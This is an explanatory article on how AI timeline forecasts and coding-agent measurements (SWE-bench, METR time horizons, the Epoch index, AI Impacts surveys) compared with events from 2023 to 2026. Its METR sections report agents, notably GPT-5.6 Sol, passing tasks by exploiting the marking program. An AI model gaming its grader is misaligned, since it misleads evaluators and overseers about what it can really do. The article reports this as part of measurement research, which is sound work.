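# How forecasts of AI timelines and coding agents have compared with events since 2023

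## What a timeline forecast says and how it can be scored

An AI timeline forecast is a prediction of when AI systems will reach a defined capability. It can be a probability distribution over future years or a single date taken from one. Such forecasts are much older than chatbots. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), a report by the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress.

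AI timelines drew much wider public attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told CBS that March that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take 20 years or less (Fortune, 2023). He singled out GPT-4 when explaining his change of mind, according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*. Within days of GPT-4's release, Leong (2023) reported in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that forecasters on Metaculus expected a weak form of general AI in a little over two years. Metaculus is a website that pools predictions from anyone who registers. By the middle of 2023, its forecast date was about 25 years earlier than it had been in early 2020, according to The Decoder.

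In an early 2023 essay, the computer scientist Matt Welsh argued that AI systems would come to write most software. *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, in Communications of the ACM, looks back on that essay. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the AI company Stability AI, told an audience at Goldman Sachs, "There's no programmers in five years."

Comparing predictions with events could help show whether such systems had really come closer or clever people were overreacting to two striking products, but many of the predictions are hard to check. Mostaque gave a date, but no probability and no rule for deciding who still counts as a programmer in 2028. Hinton's "20 years or less" allows for almost any outcome. The Metaculus questions were easier to check because they came with rules for their resolution, the decision on how a question came out. However, Leong pointed out that their dates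 were for when a system becomes publicly known, which may be later than when it exists.

### The forms a forecast takes

The easiest forecast to score gives the probability that something will happen by a set date. Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters, estimated in January 2023 how likely AGI was by various years. They gave a 31% chance by 2030, so in 2030 anyone can check whether AGI has arrived.

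A median with an interval conveys the same kind of information, but it gives years for fixed probabilities instead of probabilities for fixed years. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that he saw a 10% chance of fully automated coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Newspapers tend to print the median, though the 58-year range is at least as informative. The choice of format affects forecasters' answers, although in principle it should not. When Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers for probabilities by fixed years, the resulting median was 34 years away, compared with 17 years when they asked for the years that matched fixed probabilities.

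Other forecasters predict the highest score that any model will have reached on a benchmark by a given date, such as the end of the year. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. These forecasts can be scored soon after they are made, with little dispute about the result.

Some forecasts are dated scenarios, which describe events month by month. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that he and his co-authors chose what they thought most likely on the large points, then had to fill in details they knew to be individually unlikely. A detailed scenario will nearly always be wrong somewhere, so one wrong detail is little evidence against it. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each with a 70% chance of being right, the chance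 that all ten are right is under 3%.

A scenario's date is also a different statistic from a median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 16% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in each of 2029 and 2030, and spreads the other 50% thinly over the decades after. Her most likely year, the mode, is 2027, but her median is the end of 2030. The two differ because her forecast, like those of most AI forecasters, has a long tail of late dates.

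Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing. The team kept the story's dates because 2027 was still his modal year and, as a co-author admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, because changing them would have been annoying. When the group published a new model some months later, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported the difference as a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* rightly objects to this comparison. It also distinguishes a third statistic, the date a model produces with every parameter at its median value, which can differ noticeably from the median of many simulated runs.

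An "on trend" figure is a conditional claim about what a score or revenue will be by a given date if growth continues as before. A writer can publish one while thinking that the trend will probably not continue, but writers sometimes treat these figures as forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) returned to the figures he had given in March 2025 for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026. He scored them as his own forecasts and found that they had been too slow.

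### The choice of milestone

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a terminal or a browser to carry out a task over many steps, and a coding agent is one that works on software. It is usually easy to establish whether a given agent exists, but artificial general intelligence (AGI) is much vaguer. It means AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work, and each forecaster sets the threshold differently. Samotsvety's threshold was an adversarial Turing test, in which the system must pass for human in conversation with a highly capable judge who can call on experts and tries in good faith to unmask it.

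The AI Impacts surveys collect forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anybody adopts it. The wording of a milestone can move a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey, run by Grace and colleagues, the pooled answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about every occupation instead of every task.

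The AI Futures Project has largely given up on the term AGI and works with a ladder of narrower milestones.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman coder | The AI alone is as productive as the company would be if every coder matched its best one, worked 30 times faster and existed in 30 copies |
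| Superhuman AI researcher | The AI automates all of AI research, and chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the best one |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | At virtually all cognitive tasks, the AI is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

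The wording for the automated coder comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's December 2025 version expressed the same idea more technically. It said that a company with no human coders, whose AI coders can use 5% of its computing power, should move as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. A company could pass this test and still employ every engineer it has, because people and AI together may do better than either alone. A researcher at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, prefers another milestone. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts when AI will do 99% of the work of AI research and development.

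Forecasts can also differ because they define AGI differently, which is hard to separate from real disagreement. In October 2022, the superforecasters in a large tournament, chosen for their accuracy in earlier ones, gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares that figure with Samotsvety's 31% for the same year, which was for an AI passing a conversation test. The thirtyfold gap partly reflects real disagreement about AI, but the criteria also differed, and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed.

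### Scoring a probability

Forecasters mostly use two scoring rules, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces to papers by Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952. Here p is the stated probability and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

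Lower scores are better in both, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Suppose Ann and Ben each estimate the chance that an AI system will pass some test by December. Ann gives it 10% and Ben gives it 40%.

| | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (10%) | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Ben (40%) | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

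The system passes, so Ben scores better than the other forecaster, although both thought it was more likely to fail. Counting only right and wrong calls would have given them equal scores.

Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster minimises her expected penalty only by stating the probability she believes (*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the formal condition). Under the Brier score, if she believes q and states p, her expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so stating a higher or lower probability than she believes increases her expected penalty.

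A Brier score can never exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the stated probability of an event that happens approaches zero. The two rules can therefore disagree about which forecaster did better, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out for imperfect forecasts in general. The choice of rule matters for AI forecasts because AI has often surprised people. For example, if two events both happen, a forecaster who gave them 2% and 90% has a better average Brier score than one who gave each 25% (0.49 against 0.56), but a worse average logarithmic score (2.01 against 1.39).

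### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster is well calibrated if her probabilities match frequencies so that, for example, about one in five of the events she gives 20% happen. She can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose that half of 100 questions come out yes. One forecaster says 50% every time. Another says 90% on fifty questions, of which 45 come out yes, and 10% on the other fifty, of which 5 do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.25, because she can tell which events are more likely. Statisticians call the narrowness of a forecast its sharpness, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that proper scores measure calibration and sharpness together. A good score therefore doesn't prove good calibration, or the reverse.

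Calibration can also be judged only over many forecasts. Ann's 10% may have been exactly right, since one in ten such events should happen. Even five forecasts are too few to tell much about calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of five independent events a 20% chance, none of them will happen about 33% of the time, and two or more will happen about 26% of the time.

The problem is worse for AI questions because they are seldom independent. If a laboratory releases one unexpectedly strong model, it may break records in mathematics, coding and computer use, and everyone who expected slow progress will be wrong on all three questions. When outcomes have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, ten questions estimate an average about as precisely as two independent ones. A claim that a group is "well calibrated on AI" after a year of benchmark questions therefore mostly reflects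 how that one year turned out.

### Dates that have not come due

Most AGI forecasts point to years that have not arrived. In the meantime, people can score the short-run forecasts made alongside them, which cover benchmark scores, revenue, and the length of the tasks that agents can finish. The forecaster who best predicted benchmark scores may still be wrong about when AGI will arrive.

In a review of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute, found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict faster benchmark progress than people who expected it later. But someone who expects rapid benchmark progress can still think that benchmarks reveal little about how far away HLMI is. Epoch AI sees this question of how much benchmarks reveal as a crucial difference between Lifland, whose AGI median was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize,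 who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Even if both correctly predicted the same scores, they could still disagree just as much about when AGI will arrive.

Task length has the same weakness. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which a model succeeds with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. The AI Futures Project extrapolates it to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, but Kokotajlo concedes that he does not know whether that would require an 80% horizon of one month or of 100 years. The two are about ten doublings apart, which is more than three years even if the horizon doubles every four months. METR's researcher found a bigger problem in the same model. Changing a single parameter, which governs whether each doubling gets easier than the last, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Revenue of about $20 billion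 a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, would pass $100 trillion around the end of 2031, but nobody knows what level of revenue would amount to AGI.

A year that passes without AGI is weak evidence for the forecasters who thought it less likely. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of a certain year, another gives 2%, and it does not arrive. A reader who was undecided between them should then favour the second forecaster by about 55 to 45. Revisions also offer some evidence, because a sound forecaster's probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction. A good record in other fields may not carry over to AI timelines, since *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* finds only limited evidence that superforecasters' superior accuracy extends to technical fields such as AI or to long-range questions.

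### What a forecaster should beat

A forecast's score means little until it is compared with what a simple method would have scored. One such method assumes no change, so that next year's best benchmark score is the same as this year's. Another assumes that the trend continues. Suppose that the best score on a benchmark rose from 20% to 35% over the past year. The no-change method predicts 35% a year from now, and a straight line predicts 50%. If a forecaster predicts 45% and the result is 60%, her error of 15 points is smaller than the no-change method's 25 points but larger than the straight line's 10.

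In AI, the past trend is the harder baseline to beat. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that quantitative extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone. The trend is also harder to define, because the result depends on which past period is extended. With his other assumptions fixed, Kokotajlo's estimate for the arrival of an automated coder was 2034 under a plain exponential trend in time horizons, and 2030 under the faster doubling time of about four months seen more recently. A critic who picks the baseline after seeing the results can make almost any forecaster look good or bad.

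For arrival dates, the no-change baseline is "not this year". A person who forecasts this every January with complete confidence gets a perfect Brier score each year until AGI arrives, and an infinite logarithmic penalty in the year it does.

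## What coding agents could do, 2023 to 2026

Many short-run forecasts about coding agents predict either the share of problems the best model will solve on the SWE-bench benchmark or METR's time horizon. Both rose so quickly between 2023 and 2026 that the tests behind them began to fail as measures, so forecasts for 2024 and 2025 are easier to score than forecasts for 2026.

### SWE-bench

Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench, a coding benchmark for language models, in October 2023. Its problems come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Each starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the maintainers of one of 12 open-source Python projects later resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. It cannot see the tests used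 to grade it. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, while others check that the change has broken nothing else. The model gets credit only if its change passes all of them, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

The best model in the original paper, Claude 2 from the AI company Anthropic, solved 1.96% of the 2,294 problems. It had no tools and had to write its change in one attempt, using files that a search program had picked because they looked relevant. Later coding agents could open any file, run the code and try again after a failure. Some of the later rise in scores therefore came from better scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps.

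The benchmark also understated models' abilities. OpenAI found that some tests rejected correct repairs, some issues were too vague to work from, and some tests could fail because of the operating system or Python version. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of the problems, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this subset in August 2024. OpenAI's model GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the subset, compared with 16% of the original set.

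| Date | Model | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Original set, no tools | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33.2% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Verified | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 80.9% |

The best score on Verified rose by about 42 points in the year to August 2025, but by only six points in the following six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to faults in the problems. At least six experienced engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

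In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One issue was a request for a diagram-drawing program to take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives its function any other name fails. In another 26, the tests covered features that weren't in the issue. For example, a programmer working on the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues together. The SWE-bench problem describes one of the three, but its tests check all of them.

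The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of Verified. A model that solved all the other problems but none of these would score about 84%, so Claude Opus 4.5 had little room left to improve by solving valid problems.

A model could still score higher by remembering the answers. SWE-bench's problems and their solutions are on the public web, where AI companies collect training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, which involved the Django software, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a remark that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1.

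OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem over 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out whatever they remembered. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of both the issue and its fix when given only a problem's ID. This is good evidence that all three models were trained on some of the problems. OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

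In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other companies do the same. A rival's model held the highest score at the time, which might have given OpenAI a motive. But OpenAI published examples to support its decision, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now also labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI switched to the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of problems from the data company Scale AI. OpenAI's check for memorised answers found fewer and milder cases in that set, and no model reproduced a complete solution.

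SWE-bench Pro uses different problems from SWE-bench Verified, so its scores cannot extend the Verified series. A 2025 forecast that a model would reach, say, 90% on Verified by the end of 2026 was partly a forecast of how many faulty tests models could pass from memory. The rise from 33% to about 75% on Verified is much better evidence of progress than the last few points gained after it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

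METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time people need for them. A benchmark percentage gives little information about harder tasks that the benchmark leaves out, whereas the time horizon can in principle keep rising. The time people needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. Models from early 2025 almost always completed tasks that took people under four minutes, and rarely completed those that took over four hours.

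METR first determines how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions as the AI agents and work as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took on the task while checking it for faults.

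An agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and METR's staff look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 1 for very short tasks and falls towards 0 for very long ones. If t is the length of a task and P(t) is the probability that the agent succeeds, then

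P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

When t equals H the probability is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. The number β is the slope, and a larger β means that success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

ln(odds) = β × (ln H − ln t)

The logarithm of the odds therefore falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so

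80% horizon = H / 4^(1/β)

In December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine β, the slope of the logistic curve relating success to the logarithm of task length. The 50% horizon is 289 minutes, or 10.7 times the 80% horizon, so β = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.585. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third.

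| Length of task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 72% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The curve's slope is quite shallow. Claude Opus 4.5 would complete a third of tasks that take a person 16 hours, but would fail about one in 28 that take a person a minute. Taken literally, the curve puts its 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The 80% horizon is also sensitive to a few tasks, though less so. One slope has to fit the whole range of task lengths, so a few odd failures on very short tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon considerably.

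A time horizon of five hours refers to tasks that take people five hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. When GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

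METR's professionals also start each task unfamiliar with the project, as a freelancer or new employee would. Someone who already knew the code would usually be faster, so a task that METR rates at two hours may take that person much less time.

### From minutes to hours

METR's original set of tasks was too easy for the models of late 2025. In January 2026, METR replaced it with a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, and measured models again (METR, 2026). GPT-4's estimated time horizon fell, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, to 320 minutes. The models had not changed, so a forecast made on the old scale and scored on the new one can look too low or too high for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

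| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | METR's March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) | After |

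The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The correction of 3 March 2026 fixed a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when there is little data. It lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. The first four rows come from METR's January table, which predates the correction, so the later entries among them are probably a little too high. The effect on the long-run trend is small, since 20% is about a third of a doubling, but it could easily change the answer to a forecasting question about whether a model passes five hours.

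The time horizon doubled 7.7 times in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, or about once every four and a half months. In January, METR estimated a doubling every 131 days for models released since 2023. Its trend since 2019 was slower, with a doubling every 196 days.

METR does not test every model. As of August 2026 it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. The highest published horizon at any time can therefore be lower than the best available model could achieve.

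### Why the recent measurements are uncertain

To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks on which the agent fails. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report. A horizon of 12 hours therefore depends heavily on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. The lengths of long tasks also tend to be less reliable, because their human times are more often guesses than those of shorter tasks, as Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally.

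The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is over a year of progress. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview begins at 8.5 hours, below the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. This overlap is not good evidence that the two models are equally capable, because they attempted many of the same tasks and errors in the human times affect both estimates. But their exact horizons are largely guesswork, and METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

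Estimates of how long tasks take people are also in doubt for shorter tasks. METR's calculation treats each task's length as exactly known, even if only a few people attempted it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

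That is reassuring for anyone who extends the trend, since an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length would distort it. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and recent models' horizons would be too low compared with earlier ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

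The scale has another problem even if every human time is right. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and used the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty depends on human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian's curve also predicted success and failure on held-out data better than METR's, as measured by proper scoring rules.

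GPT-4's 3.5 minutes is near the bottom of this flat stretch, so a modest improvement could have moved its successors a long way up METR's chart. The growth up to about 30 minutes therefore probably exaggerates how much better they became. By the same argument, if the doubling time has stayed constant since then, ability has improved faster than it did before.

Cheating has caused the widest disagreement over a single model. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which often passed tasks by exploiting the marking program. Its 50% horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted those runs. The lowest figure treats them as failures and the highest as successes. Neither is quite right, because cheating doesn't show whether the agent could have done the task. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, which is more than a year and a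 half of progress at the recent pace. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

Almost all of METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

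### METR's November 2026 tests

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

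The models did much worse when the work required judgement. In one test they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another they rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Companies can train a model on coding and mathematics by rewarding it when a program confirms its answer. They have no such check for the choice of a research question, so fast growth in the time horizon may not extend to choosing one.

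The result also complicates a separate METR report from 5 November, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), that estimate rested on scores in well-specified tests, and Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence.

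The new tasks should make it possible again to measure models beyond 16 hours. But each change of tasks creates another version of the scale, and forecasts made before November 2026 referred to the older versions.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids dependence on any single set of tasks. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge as well as coding. Its statistical model gives every AI model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chooses them so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones:

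Predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, but Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the AI models' scores instead of human working times. The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-5 have no benchmark in common, but a third model shares one with each of them. The third model's two scores show how the benchmarks compare in difficulty, which puts GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same scale. Epoch AI can therefore add harder benchmarks as models reach top scores on the old ones.

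The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and everything else follows from these two choices.

| Model | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam describes a rule of thumb for converting these points into task lengths: among the models METR has measured, the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five points gained. At 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, close to the recent rate on METR's chart.

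The agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because the rule comes from METR's own measurements and both measures rely mainly on tasks whose answers are easy to check. If companies train their models heavily on such tasks, scores on both will rise together, whether or not the models get better at the rest of a programmer's work.

The ECI is still useful for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, for which METR had published no time horizon by early October 2026. It is less useful for judging forecasts about coding agents, since a model can gain points by getting better at mathematics. A rise from 150 to 160 also does not necessarily represent the same improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. Benchmark scores show fairly well which of two models is better, but the size of the gap depends on the curve that Epoch AI chose to fit.

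## Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers build the models and devise many of the tests for them, so they seem well placed to forecast progress. Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking almost identical questions each time so that it could compare the answers. Its paper on the 2024 results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls the series the largest and longest-running of its kind.

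AI Impacts invites every author it can reach who has recently published at certain leading AI venues. It used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and has used six venues since 2023. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000 people, and 15% took the survey. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting mainly people who worry about AI. AI Impacts also pays respondents about $50 for roughly 15 minutes of work.

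AI Impacts shows most respondents only a fraction of its survey questions, chosen at random. This lets it ask more questions and test several wordings of the same one. In 2023, on average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

### From answers to a single year

AI Impacts asks about dates in two formats. Some respondents name the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others give the probability that it will be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Each respondent answers in only one format.

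The two groups often disagree. In 2016, researchers asked for the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing typically chose one 40 years away, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years typically said 30%. Levermore (2023) quotes this example in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* but found that the pattern does not always hold. Of ten forecasts he checked, five were later in the fixed-years format, three were the same and two were earlier.

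Every answer consists of three points, each with a year and a probability. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts has to turn each set of points into a continuous curve and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. It uses the gamma distribution, which gives the probability density for a milestone arriving t years after the survey as

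f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

Here k controls the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over more or fewer years. The gamma function, Γ(k), makes the total probability equal 1. A program picks the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three points. Beyond the last point, the curve depends as much on the choice of the gamma distribution as on the respondent's answers.

The combined forecast is the average of all the curves. Suppose three researchers answer in 2023, and they give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, 2050 and 2090 respectively. If each has the simplest gamma curve, with k = 1, their chances of HLMI by 2044 are 88%, 42% and 20%. These average 50%, so the combined date is 2044, although none of the three chose a year near it. The median of their dates is 2050 and the mean is about 2057, so three defensible summaries of the same answers span 13 years.

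Respondents also had to assume, when giving a date for HLMI, that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" (quoted by thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*). Someone who expects a war or a ban to delay AI should therefore expect HLMI later than the date they give in the survey.

### Four rounds of dates

The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reported the combined HLMI dates from all four rounds when the latest results came out in September 2026. The table also shows when researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

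| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% year | All occupations, 50% year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2023 survey gives the 2022 HLMI date as 2060, a negligible difference. The date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 12 or 13 years earlier in what AI Impacts called "an eventful fourteen months", during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

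Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast dates for automating all occupations moved 26 years later, while the HLMI dates moved slightly earlier. It is hard to think of anything researchers could have learned about AI in those years that would justify both changes.

### Why occupations come so much later

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the same would be true of every occupation. It is therefore inconsistent to expect the automation of all occupations 56 years after HLMI.

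The two dates come from different respondents. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that 774 people answered the question about occupations and more than twice as many answered the one about HLMI. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views on average, and a gap of decades is far too large to be due to chance.

The order of the questions may contribute to the gap. Alexander points out in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the 2016 question about all occupations came at the end of a list of questions about particular jobs. Someone who has just thought about particular jobs may have more obstacles in mind than someone who reads an abstract phrase about "every task". The word "occupation" may also suggest laws and customs, although AI Impacts wants respondents to consider only what is feasible. Portfolio reported that the researchers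 who ran the 2024 round do not know why the gap is so large, but think that the definitions and how the questions were asked may explain part of it.

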